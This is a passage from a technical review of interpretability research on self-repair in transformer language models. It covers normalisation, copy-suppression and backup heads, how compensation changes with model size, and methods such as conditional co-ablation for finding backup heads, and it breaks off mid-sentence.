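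This opposition between layers appeared in ordinary runs, with nothing ablated. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input up and down. The opposition strengthened and weakened roughly in proportion. The later layer cancelled nearly everything the earlier one had written along some directions, but reinforced it along others, adding about half as much again.

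When the researchers removed the earlier layer's contribution altogether, the later layer began to write in the direction of the missing vector, most strongly in the early layers. The later layer looks like it is replacing the missing contribution, as well as no longer erasing it. The researchers caution that such a large change puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and that the effect may be unrelated to the reversal.

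It is unclear how much of the self-repair measured on logits comes from this reversal between neighbouring layers. The reversal occurs mostly in the first two thirds of the network, whereas the repair of direct effects is easiest to see in later layers. GPT-2 lacks the reversal, although GPT-2 Small has both copy suppression and backup heads.

### Repair by normalisation

Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its size. Rushing and Nanda show that this division alone can produce self-repair. The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. In these models, the attention and MLP layers at the same depth run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after the last heads.

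Let S be the divisor in the intact model and S′ the divisor after the ablation. The right token's logit is the dot product of its stored vector with the residual stream, divided by S. Ablating the head changes the stream by some amount, and this changes the head's direct effect by ΔDE, measured with the old divisor. Dividing by S′ instead of S multiplies everything by S/S′, so the new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the old logit gives

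Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's lost direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is 0.29, nearly three fifths of the direct effect, even though the output of every other head and neuron is unchanged.

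The amount restored depends on the whole logit, most of which does not come from the ablated head. If the logit were 5 and everything else stayed the same, it would fall by 0.41 and only 0.09 would be restored. With a logit of 15 and a ratio of about 1.034, the repair would be complete, and any larger ratio would leave the logit higher than before the ablation.

This counts as repair only if the divisor shrinks. Rushing and Nanda think it usually does. When a head strongly raises the right token's logit, other components are probably writing in a similar direction, so the head's output makes the residual stream longer. A replacement taken from an unrelated text is unlikely to line up with the stream in the same way. They tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they substituted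 the head's output from another text, on 99% with its average output, and on all of them with zeros. Zero ablation of another last-layer head sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head's direct effect on that logit had been positive.

Normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from a fixed bias, and makes the model more confident in whatever prediction the remaining components produce. It can't restore the information the ablation removed, so if the ablation has moved another token ahead of the right one, normalisation can't put the right one back in first place.

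The share of self-repair that comes from normalisation is difficult to determine. Rushing and Nanda calculated it as what remained after subtracting the changes in later heads and MLP layers. They divided this remainder by the ablated head's direct effect on the same token, then averaged the ratio over the 2% of tokens with the greatest direct effects. The average was around 30% in many layers of most models. They advise treating this figure as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise measurement.

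The paper's 30% average for repair by normalisation depends on how it was calculated. On many tokens a head's direct effect is tiny, and dividing by it gives enormous percentages. To stop these from swamping the average, the researchers kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. They note that, because of this cut-off, an average of 30% could partly mean that normalisation restores more than the head's entire direct effect on 30% of tokens. Selecting tokens with large direct effects also favours normalisation, since the head agrees most with the rest of the network on those tokens. Finally, the paper sometimes describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, but the calculation in its appendix gives a share of the direct effect. If the network restores only half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60%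 of the repair.

Two later experiments found that normalisation accounted for a smaller share of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge true and false statements, and found that normalisation contributed no more than 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair, of which normalisation supplied about 0.14. Its contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits, however many heads they removed.

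The methods may explain much of the gap. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a nearly identical statement, which does not necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm. Both groups also measured a difference between logits, whereas Rushing and Nanda measured a single logit. In GPT-2 XL, the correct name leads by about 4.6 logits, so a ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.09 to that difference, compared with 0.30 for a single logit of 15. To exclude the effect, Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the divisor at its value from the unablated run. They also advise against zero ablation, which changes the stream's norm the most.

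### Self-repair on ordinary text

Researchers linked copy suppression and backup heads to self-repair by studying a single kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, using GPT-2 Small and Medium, several Pythia models and Llama-7B. They ran a million tokens of the Pile through the GPT-2 and Pythia models, and fewer through Llama-7B. They treated the actual next token as the correct one.

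Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens, so an average over all the text would consist mostly of cases where the head had little effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked the tokens by each head's direct effect and averaged that head's self-repair over the top 2%, or 20,000 tokens out of a million. These averages show what happens when a head is removed where its direct effect is largest, but they provide little information about the other 98% of tokens.

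The later layers showed the partial repair already described. In Pythia-1B it appeared even in the last layer, where only the normalisation could have produced it. The amount of repair varied so much between heads that Rushing and Nanda reject simple rules such as "late heads recover 70% of their direct effects".

Averages over tokens hide even more variation. The researchers chose four heads in Pythia-410M by hand and plotted each head's direct effect on 5,000 individual tokens against the change in the logit when the head was removed. Two of the heads showed repair on average, but the amount varied very widely between tokens. For the other two, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the head's direct effect. One of these, head 20.14, had large direct effects, which suggests that later changes made up for nearly all of its contribution.

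On some tokens, repair exceeded the head's whole direct effect, and some of the mechanisms can account for this more easily than others. Normalisation overshoots whenever the logit is large enough compared with the direct effect. A substitute head can also overshoot if it copies more strongly than the head it replaces. A component that only erases part of one head's signal can't overshoot when it stops erasing, because it never subtracted more than the head added.

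### Replacement and reduced opposition

The distinction between replacing a function and ceasing to oppose it matters most when asking whether a model has a second way of doing something. A backup head that copies "Mary" when the name movers fail is a second way of producing the name. Head 10.7 lowering the logit for "Mary" less, neurons no longer erasing, and a smaller LayerNorm divisor only reduce the opposition to an answer the model already produces another way.

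Gupta and colleagues come closest to separating these sources of compensation in a single measurement. Of the 0.97 logits restored in GPT-2 XL after the loss of ten heads, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads suppressing less and about 0.14 from normalisation. The remaining 0.51, just over half, came from all the other heads and MLP layers.

Only that 0.51 could be replacement, and some of it may not be. It is a net figure, with increases in some components offsetting decreases in others. It also includes the effect of any MLP neurons that had been erasing the heads' output and stopped. Separating those neurons from true substitutes would require checking each component's contribution in the intact model. The 39% that McDougall and colleagues report for GPT-2 Small has the same limitation. The other 61% belongs to heads outside the negative pair, including some whose contributions hardly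 changed or fell.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation in general is the release of existing opposition. The backup name movers are hard to fit into that description, at least if opposition means lowering the right name's logit, because head 10.6 was already raising Mary's lead slightly before the ablation. In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads also accounted for a smaller share of the compensation as the damage grew. Once Gupta and colleagues had removed twenty or more heads, the other heads and MLP layers restored at least twice as much as the copy-suppression heads, which had little suppression left to release.

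## Does compensation weaken as models grow?

Larger models recovered less of the loss in what seems to be the only comparison of different-sized models after equal damage. Gupta and colleagues ablated name-copying heads in six Pythia models and compared them at the point where each had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution to the correct name's lead. The smallest model (410 million parameters) recovered the whole loss, while the largest (12 billion) recovered about a quarter. Backup heads still responded in the largest model, which did worse when the researchers blocked that response.

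### An exact account of the damage

The lead is a sum of contributions, so any change in it after an ablation has to come from somewhere. Gupta and colleagues use this to write the harm that reaches the output as

H = D − R − B − N

The deficit D is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose. The release R is the reduction in what the copy-suppression heads subtract from the lead. The backup response B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers. N is the change from the final normalisation. A positive R, B or N offsets part of the deficit, and a negative one adds to the harm.

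For the ten-head ablation in GPT-2 XL, the total repair D − H is 0.97 logits, with R = 0.32, B = 0.51 and N about 0.14. This multiplies the odds of the right name against the wrong one by about 2.6.

The equation always balances, because the researchers define N as the part of the change that the components' contributions don't explain. The sorting of components is less reliable. In each Pythia model, they treated the two heads that scored highest on a test for copy suppression as the suppressing heads, although only one of the two reached the test's threshold in the 410M model. If they missed a suppressing head, any release from it counts towards B.

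### Six models with equal damage

Gupta and colleagues removed heads from each model step by step and interpolated to the point where D was 0.5 logits. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have been an unfair comparison, because the top ten heads together contribute about 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another. All six models choose the right name at least 99% of the time, with an average lead of four to five logits, so a D of 0.5 logits was also a similar share of the lead in each.

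At this point, repair in the 410M model was about 0.55 logits, which left the lead slightly above its original value. In the 12B model, about 0.38 logits of the 0.5-logit reduction reached the output.

The release of suppression accounts for much of the difference. Before any ablation, the copy-suppression heads lower the lead by about 1.1 logits (25%) in the 410M model and by 0.2 logits (5%) in the 12B model, so the larger model has much less suppression to release. After release, 27% of the deficit remained in the 410M model and nearly 90% in the 12B model. The researchers suspect that smaller models need more suppression to correct an overshoot in their middle layers.

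A second test used a larger deficit, about 0.8 logits, and 2,000 new sentences. The researchers had chosen the heads and the ablation strength using other sentences. The table gives the average results in logits, with the backup response split into its attention and MLP parts. The last column is the share of the deficit restored, (D − H)/D.

| Pythia model | Deficit D | Release R | Attention part of B | MLP part of B | Normalisation N | Harm H | Restored |
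|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

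Compensation seems to drop abruptly rather than gradually as models grow. The three smallest models restored more than they had lost, the 2.8B model restored less than half, and the two largest restored about a third each. Among the small models, the 410M model relied mainly on release, whereas the 1B and 1.4B models had almost none and recovered through other attention heads.

In the 410M model, the net response of those other heads offset about 80% of what remained after release. That share was 100% or more in the 1B and 1.4B models, but only about 10% in models of 2.8B and larger (9% at 12B).

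### Backups that respond without much net repair

The net attention response at 12B was 0.07 logits, which might mean that the largest model has hardly any working backups. Gupta and colleagues tested this by preventing the response. For each model, they picked the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the increases in attention heads' contributions after the ablation. They then repeated the ablation while fixing these heads' outputs at the last position to their values from the intact run. Everything after these heads could still respond.

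In the 12B model, holding the selected heads fixed added about 0.30 logits of harm (95% interval 0.23 to 0.37), roughly four times the net attention response. The two figures can differ this much because the net response also includes heads whose contributions fell, while the selected heads are only those whose contributions rose. The selected heads also feed later components, so holding them fixed changes more than their own direct contributions.

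The set contained one head at 1B and 34 at 12B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over so many heads may include more changes that cancel each other out. They haven't tested whether this explains the decline with size.

A single term of the equation can be misleading, as it is for the 1B model. One head supplied at least 90% of the increases, and the net attention response was 1.1 logits, but holding that head fixed added only 0.10 logits of harm. When the researchers also held the copy-suppression heads fixed, harm rose from −0.13 to 0.82. The copy-suppression heads seem to have weakened their suppression only when the backup head could not respond. In the ordinary ablation, the backup head had presumably restored the prediction that they suppress, so they kept suppressing it and R was close to zero.

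Subtracting the harm in the ordinary ablation from the harm with both groups held fixed gives a rough estimate of the groups' combined response. It was 0.80 logits at 410M, 1.04 at 1B, 0.49 at 1.4B, 1.29 at 2.8B, 0.34 at 6.9B and 0.44 at 12B. The two largest models still have the lowest values, but the 2.8B model has the highest, even though it restored less than half of its deficit.

When both groups were held fixed, harm in the three largest models exceeded the deficit. Other components must have performed worse without the ablated heads, which is the downstream breakage that Rushing and Nanda describe. Some of the weak net repair in larger models may therefore be substantial repair offset by additional breakage.

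### Replications and limits

Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend when they damaged the heads by storing their weights as 4-bit integers, using better calibration than in their deliberately crude experiment on Pythia-410M. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In Meta's older OPT models, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

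Release of suppression also helped less in larger OPT models. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the share of the deficit left after release increased across four model sizes, and in the 6.7B model suppression grew slightly. That model still showed substantial repair over a full series of ablations, so its other components must have compensated.

Removing half of all the attention heads gave less consistent results. When the researchers chose sets that included many of the top name-copying heads, repair fell as models grew but stayed positive. With random sets, it was around zero, with no clear trend. Removing this many heads can also remove the backups for the heads that are lost.

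The evidence is limited to sentences about two names, generated from 30 templates, and to models with at most 12 billion parameters. The experiments also use only one trained model of each size, and the error intervals describe variation between sentences, not between training runs. A second run of the 1B model might not have a single dominant backup head.

The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so the larger models also had less text per parameter. The 12B model had about 29 times less than the 410M model. Weaker repair in the larger models could therefore come from their size or from less training relative to size. Developers now usually train models on much more text per parameter.

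Results also differ between experiments on models of about the same size. McGrath and colleagues measured 70% restoration in Chinchilla, about twice the share that Pythia-6.9B restored, but the two experiments used different ablations, prompts and measures of harm. Rushing and Nanda tested models of several sizes, but did not match the amount of damage across them.

### Removing a fixed number of heads

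Other experiments appear to show the opposite trend, because ablation often does less damage in larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the work on Mary and John) tested models on 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy from its context predicts the second half much better than the first. Ablating five induction heads destroyed 61% of this advantage in GPT-2 Small, but only 5% in GPT-2 Medium and 4% in GPT-2 Large. In Pythia, the damage fell less with size, from 60% at 160 million parameters to 41% at 2.8 billion.

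The five heads in GPT-2 Medium did contribute, but their effect was much easier to see after the removal of other heads strongly connected to them. Removing 42 such heads eliminated 75% of the advantage, and removing the five as well raised this to 93%.

This doesn't contradict the Pythia results. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads, five times as many as GPT-2 Small, so its top five may do a smaller share of the copying to begin with. If so, the model could lose little without them even if the other heads did exactly what they did before. That would be redundancy in the intact model rather than a response to damage, and only measuring the deficit could distinguish the two.

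The same problem affects *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which tested how models distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. Ablating the relevant heads did about 30 times more damage in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million, but the larger model has 16 times as many heads. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy fell more smoothly in a 14-billion-parameter model as heads were removed. The paper suggests greater capacity to compensate as a possible reason, but this is conjecture because the experiment measured accuracy, not repair.

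The design of the attention layers may matter more than size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads had to be ablated before a model lost 80% of its lead on the same name task. Three Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, needed five, two and three ablations, in order of size. Three Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each needed one. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value vectors.

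This sharing makes the counts hard to compare, because disabling one shared set in these Qwen models affects six or seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was also in the first attention layer, where damage can spoil the input of every later layer, including any backups. The two families also differ in their training data and methods, so Venkatesh could not isolate the effect of the attention design.

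### Newer kinds of model

Compensation occurs in more recent models. Gupta and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1 8B on the name task, and Ahmad and colleagues found it in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. These models are all about the same size, so they provide no evidence of a trend with size.

No one seems to have published a comparison at equal damage in models above 12 billion parameters, or a measurement of self-repair in a mixture-of-experts or reasoning model. This is a large gap because many current models are mixture-of-experts models, reasoning models or both.

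A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed up to seven of the eight active experts in a single layer of the 16-layer model OLMoE. Removing seven from any tested layer among the first ten raised the average loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to lowering the correct token's probability by about 8%. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, equivalent to a drop of about 35%, though a minority of tokens accounted for most of this increase.

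Removing early experts may do less damage because later layers compensate for them, while the last experts have no later layers to do so. A simpler explanation is that the early experts may contribute less, since removing one expert changed its layer's output about 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first. Engmann and colleagues measured the remaining loss, not the responses of later components, so their results fit either explanation.

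The equation is harder to apply to reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. It needs one position and one right token, but a damaged reasoning model may take a different route to the same answer. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) removed attention heads from such models and recorded their benchmark scores. In one pilot experiment, which replaced the heads' outputs with averages, removing five heads linked to reasoning lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing five heads from a comparison set. Benchmark scores don't measure how much the heads contributed directly or how much the network restored.

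Models can also recover while writing an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activations to push their answers off topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the question, even though its activations were still being altered. This happened in 3.8% of cases, and less often in smaller models. The trend with size is the opposite of the one in Pythia, but this is a different kind of recovery. It takes place over many tokens, with the faulty text available as input, whereas self-repair happens within the computation of a single token.

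## How can a backup be found before the primary heads fail?

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only because they removed three name movers at once. Most circuit searches test one component at a time because there are quickly too many combinations to test. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios. But testing components individually can miss those that can replace one another.

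### OR, AND and additive circuits

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show the problem with a tiny transformer in which two attention heads feed one later unit. In an OR gate, the unit needs only one of the heads. In an AND gate, it needs both. In an additive gate, it sums whatever the heads supply. If x is the sum of the two heads' outputs, the unit computes

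OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

AND: max(0, x − 1)

additive: x

Each head outputs 1 when running and 0 when ablated, except that the second head in the additive gate outputs 1.5 instead of 1. The table gives the unit's output.

| Heads running | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing both of the OR gate's heads destroys the output, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests heads one at a time may conclude that neither matters. In the AND gate, removing either head does as much damage as removing both, so single tests find both heads, but their effects add up to twice the joint effect. Only the additive gate has single effects, 1.5 and 1, that add up to the joint effect of 2.5.

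The opposite experiment, called denoising, starts from a run with both heads disabled and restores one. The usual kind of ablation is called noising. In a real language model, denoising means running the model on a different text and replacing one component's output with its output on the original text. Restoring either head of the OR gate raises the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both. It misses both heads of the AND gate, because restoring only one leaves the output at 0.

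Automated circuit searches mostly use noising. A common type deletes each component whose removal makes little difference, then continues with what is left. In an OR gate, it deletes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, so the result depends on the order of testing. This circuit works in isolation but omits the substitute.

Chen and colleagues therefore search in both directions. They classify a connection as OR if only denoising finds it, as AND if only noising does, and as additive if both do. For the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 Small, the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND connections usually combined different functions. Removing circuits found by the combined search did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The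 classification assumes that both searches return about the same number of connections. If one returns many more, some additive connections are mislabeled.

The name movers and their backups behave like an imperfect OR gate. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, Mary's lead fell by 0.28 logits, and when they removed only the eight backups, it fell by 0.30. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.30 logits, more than the 0.58 expected if their effects were additive.

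Single heads show the same pattern. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested every head in GPT-2 Small both by restoring it and by removing it, using sentences with three unrelated names as the different text. Restoring name mover 9.9 raised Mary's lead by 2.58 logits, more than restoring any other head. Removing it from a normal run lowered the lead by only 0.29 logits, which ranked it twelfth. They call the difference (−2.28, calculated before rounding) an interaction because it measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

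MLP layers can be partly redundant too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favour endings above 32. Removing the second MLP layer reduced this preference by 0.37 logits, and removing the third reduced it by 0.52. Removing both reduced it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum of the two separate reductions.

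### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues look for backups by testing each head twice, once while the primary heads are working and once after removing them. A backup should matter more the second time. They call the method conditional co-ablation, and the score for a candidate head u and a primary set S is

growth(u) = E(u, with S removed) − E(u, with S intact)

Here E measures how much the model's output changes when u is ablated. For each prompt, it is the variance of the changes in the tokens' logits, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. The final value is the average over prompts. If ablating a head lowers the logit of a token with 80% probability by 1 and leaves the other logits alone, E is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it lowers every logit by 1, E is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities stay the same. Since E covers the whole vocabulary, the researcher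 doesn't need to specify a right and a wrong answer.

If a head's E rises from 0.01 to 0.09 when the primary heads are removed, its growth is 0.08. A head whose E stays at 0.20 has more effect on the output, but its growth is zero, so it ranks lower as a possible backup.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and calculate E relative to those logits.
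3. Ablate the whole primary set and store the new logits.
4. Ablate each candidate together with the primary set and calculate E relative to the new logits.
5. Subtract each candidate's first E from its second, and rank the candidates by the result.

With the three name movers as the primary set, 141 candidates remain. Scoring them takes 284 evaluations of the model on the chosen prompts, two for each candidate and two for the reference logits. The number of evaluations grows linearly with the number of candidates, and the method needs no gradients. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, it took about six seconds for GPT-2 Small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B.

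When there are several primary heads, a backup may have an effect only if they are all removed together. For example, if any one of three primary heads is enough to keep the backup from having an effect, removing them one at a time will not reveal it.

### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head for as long as the primary heads work. Their example has a backup with activation b and an irrelevant head with activation n, both equal to 1. The primary path has the value q, which is 1 when it works and 0 when it has been removed. The strength of the answer's signal is

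q + (1 − q) × b

The irrelevant head doesn't appear in the formula, so ablating it never changes the signal. While q is 1, the second term is zero whatever the value of b, so ablating the backup changes nothing either. Both gradients are also zero, because a small change in either head's activation has no effect. Since the two heads have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, any score calculated from only these three must rank them equally. Once q is 0, the signal equals b, and ablating the backup removes the signal.

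The proof applies only to information about one head at a time. It shows that a backup could have exactly zero effect in the intact model, but not that training produces such backups. Information about how heads relate to one another can reveal more. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, without ablating anything. This found the known backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did. Ranking heads by their attention to "Mary" from the last position worked slightly better, but it requires knowing what a name mover does.

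### Results for the name movers

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed scored 0.758, so much of the improvement came from subtracting the effect each head had before the removal.

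An analyst would still need to check the results by hand, because only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20.

The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had found these backups by removing the same three name movers. To get labels that did not depend on this removal, Gong and colleagues selected heads that attend to "Mary" and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. They found five such heads, three of which were among the original eight. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the new list and ordinary single ablation scored 0.444. Single ablation was bound to score poorly because the selected heads had small contributions, but the 0.983 score shows that conditional co-ablation can work with labels from another source.

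The ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes, not just on how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to Mary's lead, change in the output and depth in the network. Using each of these trios as the primary set gave an average score of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The primary set need not be complete, since a single name mover gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

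The next table gives the direct contributions to Mary's lead, in logits, before and after removing the name movers. The rows for heads don't add up to the lead because other components also contribute.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Mary's lead | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The known backups nearly tripled their contribution, an increase of 1.11 logits. The other 133 heads together increased theirs by 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the heads' compensation. Part of the other heads' increase probably comes from weaker suppression by the two negative name movers.

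The 11% fall in the lead is larger than the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported, partly because their initial lead was larger. The same fall of 0.28 logits would have been 8% of their lead. The type of ablation probably explains some of the remaining difference, since Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. The two studies also used different sentences, and no one seems to have compared the two ablations on the same sentences.

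### Do the recovered heads carry the repair?

A head's growth score could rise without the head helping to preserve the answer. To check this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held selected heads fixed, as Gupta and colleagues did in Pythia. Holding the eight known backups fixed reduced Mary's lead by a further 0.57 logits, compared with 0.90 for the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation and 0.27, with wide variation, for eight random heads. Two of the known backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond to this ablation, so the other six must account for the whole 0.57.

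This shows that the selected heads' response helps to maintain the answer, but it is a poor test of whether they are the right heads. The eight heads chosen by the best attribution method for the intact model gave a larger loss of 1.36 logits, even though none of them is a known backup.

A further test uses Wang and colleagues' completeness requirement, which says that removing heads should have the same effect on a circuit as on the full model. Gong and colleagues measured how much Mary's lead changed when they removed the name movers, first from the full model and then from a circuit without the backups. The two changes differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation to the circuit reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50.

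The circuit with the known backups had a gap of 0.30, so the method's selection was slightly better by this measure. Selecting eight heads only by their effect after the removal reduced the gap to 0.18, even though just one of them was a known backup. A small gap can therefore come from heads that happen to produce the right total.

A stricter comparison removes the selected heads along with the name movers. The resulting lead differed from the lead after removing the known backups by an average of 0.99 logits, compared with 1.24 for random heads. Conditional co-ablation is therefore much better at ranking likely backups than at choosing eight heads that reproduce the effect of the known ones.

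### Attribution methods and interactions

Self-repair also causes errors in attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of replacing each component, all at once. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that the method can miss an important component when later components offset most of its direct effect. For example, if an ablation directly lowers a logit by 1.0 and later components restore 0.9, the true effect is −0.1. If the method estimates the restoration as 1.0, the component appears to have no effect.

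A correction called GradDrop repeats the gradient calculation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that compensates for a component makes that component's direct effect visible again. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered three important neurons that the original method had ranked far too low. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

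GradDrop can reveal a primary component whose loss the network would repair. It is less suited to finding the backup because it measures gradients in the intact model, where a dormant backup may have none. On the backup name movers, it scored 0.665 when applied only to the intact model, and 0.938 when Gong and colleagues applied it before and after removing the name movers and took the difference. Comparing the two conditions therefore appears to matter more than the choice between gradients and ablation.

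Denoising, which restores heads one at a time, can reveal some backups without first naming a primary set. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it, the four backups that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th, but when they removed heads instead, the same four ranked between 15th and 128th. Denoising also missed most of the heads that detect the repeated "John", because restoring one of them has little effect in a sentence with three different names, where there is no repetition to detect.

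However, a high rank under denoising doesn't show that a head compensates for the name movers. For three of those four backups (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), ablating the head had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The effect changed more for heads that are less similar to name movers. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, and head 11.2 went from lowering Mary's lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. These are total effects, so heads 10.1 and 10.10 may still have written more towards "Mary" while later components offset the increase.

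### Beyond the known backups

Conditional co-ablation has much weaker support outside the name movers. Gong and colleagues tested it on four groups of primary heads, with three forms of prompt for each. They held each remaining head fixed after the ablation to measure how much repair it carried, then compared this with the head's growth score. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.123. It was 0.03 for the heads that detect repeated tokens, and only 0.20 even for the name movers. Most heads carry little repair, and noise in how those heads are ranked may lower the correlation, but the score is still a weak guide to how much repair a given head provides.

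Gong and colleagues also tried eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by the method. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads and ten random ones. In five models, it also did more damage than removing the four and the next ten induction heads. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.7 times that from random heads. GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, did slightly better at 6.9 times. The experiment measured total damage, which can be large even if the ten extra heads were already important before the induction heads were removed.

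Conditional co-ablation can find what replaces a known group of primary heads, but the analyst must supply that group because the method can't discover both the group and its replacement. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes a more general approach that changes many components together in planned combinations and estimates the effects of single components and pairs from the results. In a test with 64 components and planted effects, this recovered pair effects that one-at-a-time methods had missed. But a search limited to pairs would still miss a behaviour that any one of three heads can sustain, because removing any two of them changes nothing.

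## Is a backup dormant, or already acting in the intact model?

In 2026, two groups disagreed about whether the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are already active in the intact model. Gong and colleagues call these heads dormant and write that removing the name movers activates them. Ahmad and colleagues argued in October that ablation activates nothing. They say the components that compensate were already working against the primary ones in the intact model, and that ablation only removes the primary ones. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues think this opposition is the single explanation.

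The answer affects how researchers should look for backups. If a component does nothing until the primary heads fail, researchers have to disable those heads to find it. If the component responds in proportion to their output, weakening the heads slightly should be enough.

### Contribution as a function of dose

Ahmad and colleagues measured compensation at several points on their dose scale, where λ = +1 leaves a component's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They measured the correct answer's lead as the difference between the average logits for several spellings of "true" and of "false", right after the word "Answer:". For each model, they kept only the pairs of statements it classified correctly, roughly 480 to 600 pairs.

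In each model, the researchers identified a core of one or two neurons that carries much of the verdict. Reversing the core's signal reduced the right verdict's lead by 53% to 57%. They then held the core's signal at different levels and measured what later components contributed at each one. Most of these components are single neurons, and the rest are single directions in which a head or an MLP layer writes, so the researchers call them all directions.

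To measure a direction's contribution, E, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, which has the opposite verdict. E is how much this replacement reduces the right verdict's lead. It is positive when the direction supports the right verdict and negative when the direction opposes it. They kept the core at the chosen dose for both statements, so E measures the direction's effect in the damaged model.

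Between λ = +1 and λ = −1, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

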